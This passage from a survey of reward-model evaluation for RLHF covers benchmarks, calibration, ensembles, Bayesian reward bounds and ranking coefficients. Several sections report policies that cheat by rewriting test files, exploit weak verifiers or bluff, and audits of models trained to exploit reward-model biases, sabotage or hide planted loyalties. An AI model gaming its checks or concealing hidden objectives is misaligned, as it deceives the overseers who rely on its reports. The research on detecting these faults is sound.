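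Testing whether a reward model suits one person is harder. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had a language model write one answer that met a particular user's wishes and one that avoided meeting them. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest category. But the reward models received no information about the user in the main test, so they could do better than chance only where most people share the user's wishes or where the answers also differed in other ways. Human checkers did rate the answers that avoided the user's wishes somewhat less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others. Giving the models the user's raw history made them less accurate, but giving them a list of likely wishes inferred from that history often helped.

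The authors say that their benchmark strongly predicts how well policies will perform, but across six reward models the rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The two older benchmarks they compared with theirs did worse.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, questions whether general benchmarks can work for some purposes. For example, what a chatbot should refuse depends on the organisation that runs it. Organisations with different rules need different reward models, and ranking those models on one scale would not help them choose. Each organisation needs held-out comparisons from raters who follow its own rules.

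### What scored the trained policies

All of these studies compare a reward model's score with the quality of the trained policy, so they also need a way to measure that quality. This table reports different kinds of correlation, which are not directly comparable.

| Study | Measure tested | Correlation with trained policies | What scored the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.61 | Another of the ten reward models |
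| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | 0.83 | ArmoRM |
| Shang and colleagues | Harm-aware accuracy | Below 0.4 | ArmoRM |
| Lai and colleagues | Correct choice and reason | 0.95 | Eight public benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cultural benchmark | Above 0.77 | A knowledge test and GPT-4o's ratings |
| Ma and colleagues | Personal benchmark | 0.37 | A Qwen model with the benchmark's own rubrics |

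All of these researchers except Wen and colleagues were testing a measure they had proposed themselves. They had to choose among many models, tasks and settings, and an outside group has more reason to try the ones that might make the measure fail.

Gehrmann argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take in a text and return a judgement of its quality. Checking a reward model against policies that another model has scored therefore means checking one automatic metric against another. The scoring model also needs validating, usually by its accuracy on human comparisons, which is the measure whose value was in question.

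Two automatic judges can agree with each other far more often than either agrees with people. Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Two of the strongest models gave the same answer 89% of the time but matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann concludes that the two models were responding to similar features of the text.

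When Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with their best reward model, the policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 61.7. Scores fell slightly on the five benchmarks for mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions. The whole improvement came from three chat benchmarks, where language models judge the answers. The correlation of 0.95 therefore depends largely on whether those models judge answers as people do.

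Ma and colleagues found that their judge and human raters favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs. These were the benchmark's own pairs, in which one answer met the user's wishes and the other deliberately avoided them. Answers from two policies trained on different reward models would usually differ much less, and the judge might be less reliable at telling them apart. The only ways to avoid relying on a judge that itself needs checking are to have people compare the trained policies or to use tasks whose answers can be checked without anyone's opinion.

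## Tasks with checkable answers and faults planted on purpose

A mathematics problem has a correct answer regardless of what people think. A program can compare a chatbot's answer with an answer key, or run the chatbot's code against tests, and an evaluator can then check whether the reward model scored the correct answers higher. Where no key exists, researchers can plant a known fault in a language model and test whether auditors can find it.

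### Reward models against an answer key

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that tests reward models on correctness and human preference. The correctness part covers general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 answers, so the right and wrong ones look much alike. The researchers dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly because a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess. The preference part consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

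Given one right and one wrong answer, the best reward model picked the right one 69% of the time on average. Two well-known reward models did worse than chance on code, at 49% and 44%.

To find out which part of the benchmark better predicts the result of training, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-ranked answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama to prefer the top-ranked answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

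The policies' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, which means the highest-rated policy would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the lowest-rated one. Llama scored 1178 before the extra training, and four of the nine reward models produced a policy that rated slightly lower than that, though the differences are within the margin of error.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77. With only nine policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, and the result is less certain still because the researchers had tried many measures. Correctness was a weaker predictor. For example, the larger of two InternLM2 reward models was more accurate on the answer-key tasks, at 63% against 60%, but its policy's rating was 31 points lower. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the preference measures predicted them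 slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before.

A reward model's score on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted people's ratings of the trained policies better than its average score did. The researchers suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Their trial is unusual in having people judge the trained policies, but it used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers, so the same reward models might perform differently with it.

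### The gap between reward and correctness during training

An evaluator can follow a reward model through reinforcement learning by checking every answer against the key and keeping the result out of the training. If the reward $\hat{r}_i$ is a probability between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap at a given step is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{r}_i - c_i)$$

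A constant gap may do no harm, but a growing one is a sign of overoptimisation.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used this method on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. At each of 100 steps, the model answered 32 mathematics problems eight times each, for a total of 25,600 answers per run. The reward came from a much larger "decision model" built by their company, FuturixAI. Without seeing the answer key, the decision model estimates the probability that a final answer is correct. They compared it with an ordinary language-model judge built on the same underlying model.

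They wanted the reward to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, they sorted the answers into ten bins by reward and calculated

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average reward in } b - \text{share correct in } b\,\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The decision model's error was 0.074 and the ordinary judge's was 0.141. The decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, while the ordinary judge's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below it. Neither judge overpaid the policy on average.

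| Reward used in training | Accuracy on 500 new problems |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics regardless of the reward. The decision model did about as well as the answer key. However, its lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance, so halving the calibration error did not clearly lead to a better policy. One reason is that in 57% of cases the eight answers to a problem were all correct or all incorrect, which left the judges nothing useful to rank.

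Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a reward is informative. If a policy is right 70% of the time, a judge that gives every answer 0.7 has no calibration error and no gap, but the policy learns nothing from it. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one, which was 95.6% of the time with the decision model and 94.3% with the ordinary judge.

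The decision model was less reliable on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the model's estimated probability of a correct answer averaged 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The researchers had calibrated the model on 1,024 answers of mixed difficulty, and the calibration did not carry over to the hard problems. The trained policy reached 74.1% on the new problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key. Each result comes from a single training run, and 100 steps may be too few to expose a judge's weaknesses.

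Without an answer key, the training record can't show whether correctness is rising. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of answers at the start of training and 90% at the end. If 30% of the accepted answers are wrong at the start and 60% at the end, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 42% to 36%. If 30% of the accepted answers are still wrong at the end, that share rises to 63%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an example of a training record that fits three different histories of correctness. In another of its experiments, correctness rose and then fell, which is the usual overoptimisation pattern.

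Even a few known answers can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on a language model's judgements and found that reward kept rising late in training while accuracy collapsed. Giving the judge the true answer for 10% of its evaluations kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly. A developer whose tasks are partly checkable could do the same, but would need to withhold some known answers from the judge to test whether it worked.

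### What an answer key misses

Answer keys can contain mistakes, and policies can exploit tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, but it can also edit the file that checks its work. It can pass by solving the problem, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always returns "true". The researchers keep the original problem, so they can tell these apart. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used this task and found that a policy trained only to pass the editable test quickly learned to cheat. Adding a second reward for outputs that resembled example solutions nearly eliminated the cheating, even though 10% of the examples contained cheating.

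A weak test can do damage even if it is harder to edit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact one scored every answer. In every repetition, training on one of the weakened verifiers gave lower true reward than training on the exact one. The paper also points out that answer keys for mathematics and code check whether an answer is right but not how the policy reached it, so bad reasoning can go unnoticed when the answer is correct.

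Most of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against an answer key. A program can check a calculation, but not whether the explanation was patient, whether the user needed a different calculation, or whether the chatbot was honest about its uncertainty. Rewards based on an answer key can even encourage bluffing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a scheme that rewards a model for declaring a program correct without evidence, whether or not it is correct. Models that were better at producing machine-checkable evidence bluffed less.

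### Whether reliability carries over to other tasks

A developer would like to test a reward model on mathematics and then trust it on advice. The best available evidence concerns transfer between tasks that all have answer keys, where researchers can see the failures. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the calibration from mathematics to other subjects. Among answers to which the decision model gave a probability above 0.9, 94% were right on general knowledge but only 74% on code. A hundred labelled coding answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but without an answer key the developer would not have known about the error.

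Even within one task, a reward model can be reliable at one kind of judgment and unreliable at another. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that judges the individual steps of an AI system operating a computer. It judged 86% of the steps correctly, but its step scores correctly predicted the outcome of the whole task only 55% of the time. Further training raised these figures to 91% and 60%.

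General ability doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Gehrmann's tests of whether a summary is faithful to its source, the judgements of a model trained for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements. The best general-purpose language model was much newer but reached 0.50.

For tasks without an exact answer key, researchers sometimes use a panel of stronger judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one for medical and scientific answers that a language model graded against lists of criteria. A grader that agreed with the panel 92% of the time allowed less exploitation than one that agreed 76% to 82% of the time. Even with the better grader, the policy still earned credit for criteria that the panel judged unmet. The panel can make mistakes too, so the true amount of exploitation is unknown.

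*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examines how well policies, rather than reward models, transfer between tasks. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. Training with an answer key produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks. Good mathematics results after RLHF are therefore weak evidence that the reward model judged the chat answers well, because the policy may have improved at mathematics even if the reward model judged them poorly.

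### A model trained to exploit reward models

Answer keys do little to reveal that a policy has learned to exploit its reward model in ways nobody thought to test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku this fault. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude on generated documents that presented the biases as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

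The trained model also exploited the other five biases, and new ones described in its prompt. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models were described as favouring, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to hide this tendency.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the 52 biases, and list at least 90% of the rest.

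| Team | Access | Result | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | The same, without one interpretability tool | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the generated documents, which made up 0.01% of the general text they received. Team 1 found them through features of the model's internal activity. Team 3 made the model begin its answers with a phrase about what it should remember not to mention, and the answers then mentioned reward models. Team 4 listed fewer than 15% of the biases. The teams differed in size and experience, so access may not be the only reason Team 4 did worse.

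Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the experiment, calls access to the training data crucial. It also warns that there may be no small set of documents explaining a real fault. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the data, using the same text that Team 1 had given the model, would also have found the documents.

### Later audits

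Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but automated auditors can start each run without that knowledge. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four models, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. An automated auditor investigated each of the 56 models 16 times. It made ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success.

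With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of text written by another model, raised this to 58.0%. How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone.

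An auditor that reports faults everywhere would find every planted one, so some tests include models without a fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotaging models were not trained to hide their sabotage, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often the audit raises false alarms.

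Researchers have also reused the original biases to test new tools. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that training has made more likely. On Spanish text, it picked out colour words. This matched a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers, one of the five biases that Marks and colleagues had never rewarded.

### Why planted faults are weak evidence about natural ones

Suppose an audit finds 70% of planted faults and 14 natural ones. If natural faults are equally easy to find, the model has about 20 of them and the audit has missed about 6. If the audit finds natural faults at half the rate of planted ones, the model has about 40 and the audit has missed about 26. We can't tell from the planted faults which estimate is right, because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones.

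There are good reasons to expect planted faults to differ from natural ones. Someone has to think of a fault and describe it before planting it, and the faults that worry developers most may be ones nobody has thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour changes a small and readable part of the model, while a natural fault may emerge from training as a whole. But researchers often train models to hide the planted fault, which could make it harder to find than a natural one.

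Planting a fault can also fail or cause other damage. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than an unaltered model. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

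In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that many models with planted faults from two earlier projects had become worse at ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), one interpretability tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail because planting the fault damaged the model, rather than because the fault is hard to detect.

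Planted faults are still useful because researchers can count how many an audit misses. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit is poor. Anthropic compares planted faults to the capture-the-flag contests in which security specialists practise breaking into systems. There is also some evidence that skill at finding planted faults carries over to unplanted ones. One automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours, and another from the same project found unplanted ones in Claude 4.

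A developer could run the same kind of test on an RLHF pipeline. One person secretly changes some comparisons to favour, for example, answers that agree with the user, and colleagues then apply their usual checks to the reward model and the policy. If the colleagues miss a bias that the trained policy clearly shows, the checks are too weak for faults of that kind. If they find it, the developer should try subtler biases and other ways of planting them before relying on the checks.

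## Checks that need no reference reward

A developer who doesn't know the true reward and has no trusted judge can still examine the reward model, compare it with other reward models, or check whether it ranks a few complete runs the way a person does. Researchers have tested nearly all of these checks on tasks where the true reward is known, so there is little evidence about how they perform on tasks where it is unknown.

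### Inspecting what a reward responds to

A reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) illustrates this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to a strange city can't predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive.

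Michaud and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. One kind shows how quickly the reward changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. Another shows how much the reward changes when each patch of the picture is blurred in turn. Researchers can use a map to guess what the model is using, then test the guess with altered inputs, such as a picture with an object removed.

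In one experiment, an agent on a small grid received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners and 0 otherwise. The reward model's input was a pair of pictures, one from before each step and one from after. The correct rule needs both, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. The saliency map showed that the model relied almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. When they deleted the goal, the model gave a reward near 1 to an agent that had not reached a goal. When they put a goal in each corner, it gave about 0 to an agent that had just reached one while the other was still visible.

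This model's task was easy because it learned directly from the true reward of every step. Comparisons contain less information and more errors, so a model trained on them could easily learn similar shortcuts.

The shortcut did little harm when Michaud and colleagues trained policies on a new grid with goals in both corners. The learned rewards there were far from the true ones, but the policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward, because covering a goal still earned more than not covering one. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, since the agent would head for that object. In the Atari game Seaquest, the map showed that a reward model's output depended on the score on the screen. The output became noisy when the researchers hid the score, but a policy trained on the noisy reward still did fairly well. Inspection can therefore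 show that a reward depends on the wrong thing, but not whether a policy trained on it will behave badly.

A chatbot's reward model can be tested with pairs of answers that differ in one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models they tested favoured the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs. Even a small bonus for such a feature matters, because a policy can gain it on every prompt.

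Changing a single feature of a text is harder than deleting an object from a picture. Adding three sentences to an answer usually adds information too, which may be why the reward rises. Developers also have to think of a feature before they can test it. A developer who tests for length, flattery and bullet points would not discover that a reward model favours recipes with chocolate, one of the biases that Marks and colleagues invented for their audit. Some results are also hard to interpret without knowing what users want. A reward that rises when an answer gains empty padding is clearly faulty, but one that rises when an answer gains a worked example may be correct.

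### Disagreement between reward models

Another check is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. The models usually train on the same comparisons and differ only in random choices, such as the order of the data. If their scores for an answer are similar, the comparisons probably determine how to score it, but if the scores vary widely, the models are extrapolating. When training the policy, a developer can use the ensemble's lowest score as the reward, or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

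These invented scores show what taking the minimum can and can't do:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and good | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 4.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Nonsense that all three overrate | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks the first kind of nonsense above the good answer, and taking the minimum corrects this. Neither method helps with the second kind, because the models' scores for it are as close together as their scores for the good answer.

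Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of reward models with a gold reward model as the reference. For best-of-n sampling, combining the members' scores cautiously almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one pretrained model. But neither kind eliminated the exploitation of reward errors, because every member made some of the same errors.

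As with clusters of reward models, agreement within an ensemble can hide shared errors. Suppose each model's error on an answer has an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. For $n$ models,

$$\text{expected variance between models} = \sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad \text{error variance of their average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

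With five models and a correlation of 0.9, the models typically differ by about $0.32\sigma$, while their average is typically wrong by about $0.96\sigma$. Adding more models barely helps, since the average's typical error can't fall below about $0.95\sigma$.

Models with the same pretraining are likely to share errors because pretraining largely determines which features of a text they can easily detect. If length is easy to detect and accuracy is hard, each model will rely on length whatever its random seed. Pretraining the models separately makes shared errors less likely, but it is expensive and doesn't help if the raters favoured longer answers.

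### A probability distribution over rewards

An ensemble offers a handful of guesses at the reward, while Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each of many possible rewards according to how well it explains the comparisons. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made this practical for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX.

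They first trained a neural network to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, or features. The network learned partly from the comparisons and partly from tasks that needed no rater, such as predicting the next screen. They then froze the network and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If $\Phi_i$ holds the totals of the features over run $i$, and $w$ holds the weights, then

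$$P(w \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i \prec j} \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_i} + e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j}}$$

The product covers every pair in which run $j$ was preferred. $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of each set of weights before seeing any choices, and $\beta$ is the rater's assumed consistency. A sampling program draws sets of weights in proportion to their probability given the choices. From 12 ranked runs, which form 66 pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 sets in about five minutes. The older method, which trains a new policy for each reward it considers, took more than ten hours to draw one set.

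To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the developer runs it and averages the feature totals to get $\Phi_\pi$. The policy's value under any sampled reward is $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$, so one matrix multiplication gives its value under all 100,000 sampled rewards. The fifth percentile of these values is a lower bound. If the method's assumptions are correct, there is a 95% probability that the policy's true value is at least that high.

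Brown and colleagues calculated the bound for policies of varying quality, including ones that did nothing:

| Game | Policy | Average predicted value | Fifth percentile | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest partly trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | Strongest partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Weakest partly trained | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
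| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy has the highest average predicted value, so a developer who looked only at averages would have chosen it. It survives for about 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops, and a tiny reward for each step adds up. But idling earns a slightly positive reward per step under some of the sampled reward functions and a slightly negative one under others. The fifth percentile is only −0.016 per step, but over such a long run this adds up to a very low bound, which shows that the policy is risky.

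In Breakout, the bound ranks the policies incorrectly. The best policy has by far the lowest bound, and the idle policy, which never releases the ball, has a higher bound than a policy that scores points. Brown and colleagues point out that the best of the 12 ranked runs had scored only 32, so the data contained no evidence of whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good or bad. They added one run from the best policy, ranked above the original 12, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. The best policy's bound became 289.1 and the idle policy's became −13.5. A low bound thus indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which may be excellent or terrible, and it may be most useful for choosing which behaviour a person should look at next.

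The method also ranked people's play correctly. One player pretended to play Beam Rider, moving and firing while trying not to hit anything. That run received a bound of 2.4, compared with 5.8 for a good player and 4.5 for a bad player who was trying. The learned reward therefore depended on hitting enemies, not just on moving and firing.

The 95% figure depends on raters choosing by the Bradley–Terry formula with the assumed consistency, though in the Atari tests the preferences came from the game score. It also depends on a reasonable prior and on the true reward being a weighted sum of the 64 features. If the network has discarded something important, such as a small bullet, every sampled reward will ignore it, and the bound can be wrong even when the stated confidence is high. The bound also has no natural unit, because Brown and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights. A developer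 can compare the bounds of different policies but can't convert them into points.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how closely a reward's ranking of complete runs matches a person's. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

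$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a car can complete its trip for a reward of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A fourth option completes the trip nine times in ten and crashes otherwise, so its average reward is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

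When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it has most of the limitations of held-out accuracy. Its main advantage is that people compare options like the gamble, and those preferences constrain the size of a reward as well as its sign. The reward for crashing has to be below −90 to match the preference of a person who would rather stay parked. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential shaping cannot change the coefficient if the options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, but sometimes can if they don't.

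A study with eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. The task was a grid game in which an agent must eat but can't do so while thirsty. Participants saw a "domain expert's" ranking of 12 runs and had to pick the better of two reward functions. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient. The expert was in fact a program that ranked the runs by how long the agent avoided hunger, which is also how the researchers judged the policies. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking behind it is perfect.

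In the follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. The preferences came from one author, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants could see how their reward scored the clips, and six also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but its true size is uncertain because the groups are so small.

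Participants still adjusted the weights more than 40 times on average, so the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. The smooth version limits how much any one comparison can add to the loss, which makes the result less sensitive to wrong labels. On three simulated tasks, these models matched or outperformed models trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. But a developer who trains on the coefficient needs new comparisons for the check, because a high value on the training comparisons is not independent evidence.

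Wang and colleagues at Nanjing University argue that pairwise agreement is too coarse to separate a good reward from a mediocre one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) builds a longer ranking from pairs of runs and measures how closely the reward reproduces that ranking. It assumes that every preferred run comes from a single expert who is optimal under the unknown reward, and that every rejected run comes from a single worse policy.

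The method first uses the preferred runs to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as the expert would. Next, it trains a policy $\pi_1$ to copy the rejected runs. It then improves that policy in small steps:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}_k(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\bar{Q}_k(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that $\pi_k$ would take, and a larger $\alpha$ means smaller steps. Each update makes actions that lead to better results under the expert more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that with exact estimates every policy in the sequence is better than the last, and that the sequence ends at the expert. The result is a ranking of policies by true value, made without knowing the true reward.

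To test a candidate reward, the method runs each policy from the starting states in the data, adds up the candidate's rewards, and compares the resulting ranking with the known one. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over the starting states. If there are five policies and the candidate swaps the top two, the correlation is 0.9. The developer doesn't have to train a policy on the candidate reward, but does need an environment to run the ranked policies in.

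Wang and colleagues tried both coefficients on a grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on a simulated two-legged runner. They built five rewards, ordered from highest to lowest expected quality.

| Candidate reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid | PPAC, runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
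| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the rewards that TAC can't. But every pair in this test compared an expert run with a mediocre one, so even a badly distorted reward could rank every pair correctly. TAC would have had more informative comparisons if the runs had varied more, as Muslimani and colleagues recommend.

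The assumption about experts is a bigger concern. The preferred runs in these tests roughly satisfied it because they came from agents trained on the true reward until they performed well. In RLHF, the preferred answer is only the better of two, usually from the same model, and it can lose the next comparison. If the winners aren't optimal, the generated policies aren't guaranteed to improve at each step, and the method may score a reward lower because it is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking becomes unreliable when there are too few runs to estimate $Q$ well, and that a high score covers only the kinds of behaviour in the data.

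### Choosing settings and checkpoints blind

Anyone who trains a policy has to choose settings, such as the learning rate, and decide which saved checkpoint to keep. Researchers working on a benchmark can make these choices using the true reward, which is hidden from the algorithms. Lee and colleagues optimised every algorithm's settings separately for each environment, presumably using the true score, since that was how they measured performance. The algorithms learn from a limited number of comparisons, but researchers can check the true score as often as they like while tuning. A real user can't check it at all, so published results probably overstate the performance that user would get.

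*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters in imitation learning, a related field that trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded runs. Imitation learning is also meant for tasks without a known reward, but its researchers usually tune on the hidden reward too. Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents with three algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 combinations of settings and picks the best agent by a measure that needs no reward, and checked how well that agent actually performed.

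When the researchers chose settings by the hidden reward, all three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. The best substitute for that reward was state divergence, which measures how much the situations an agent gets into differ from those in the expert's runs. Choosing both the algorithm and its settings by state divergence gave average scores close to the expert's. But on the four tasks with a robot hand, each algorithm on its own did much worse when a substitute was used to choose its settings than when the hidden reward was used. An algorithm's published score can therefore be far higher than the score someone without the reward would get with it.

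The agent's own learned reward, which RLHF developers watch during training, was one of the worst measures to choose by. Hussenot and colleagues suggest that it failed in one of the algorithms because the learned reward keeps changing, which makes scores from different runs hard to compare. A frozen reward model avoids that problem but can still be overoptimised.

Copying settings from a task with a known reward was also unreliable. For one algorithm, settings chosen on a one-legged hopping robot reached only 12% of the expert's score on a four-legged robot, while settings chosen on the four-legged robot itself reached 103%. A developer could not have foreseen this failure from the hopping task. The four-legged robot's settings did transfer to the hopping robot, where they reached 109% of the expert's score.

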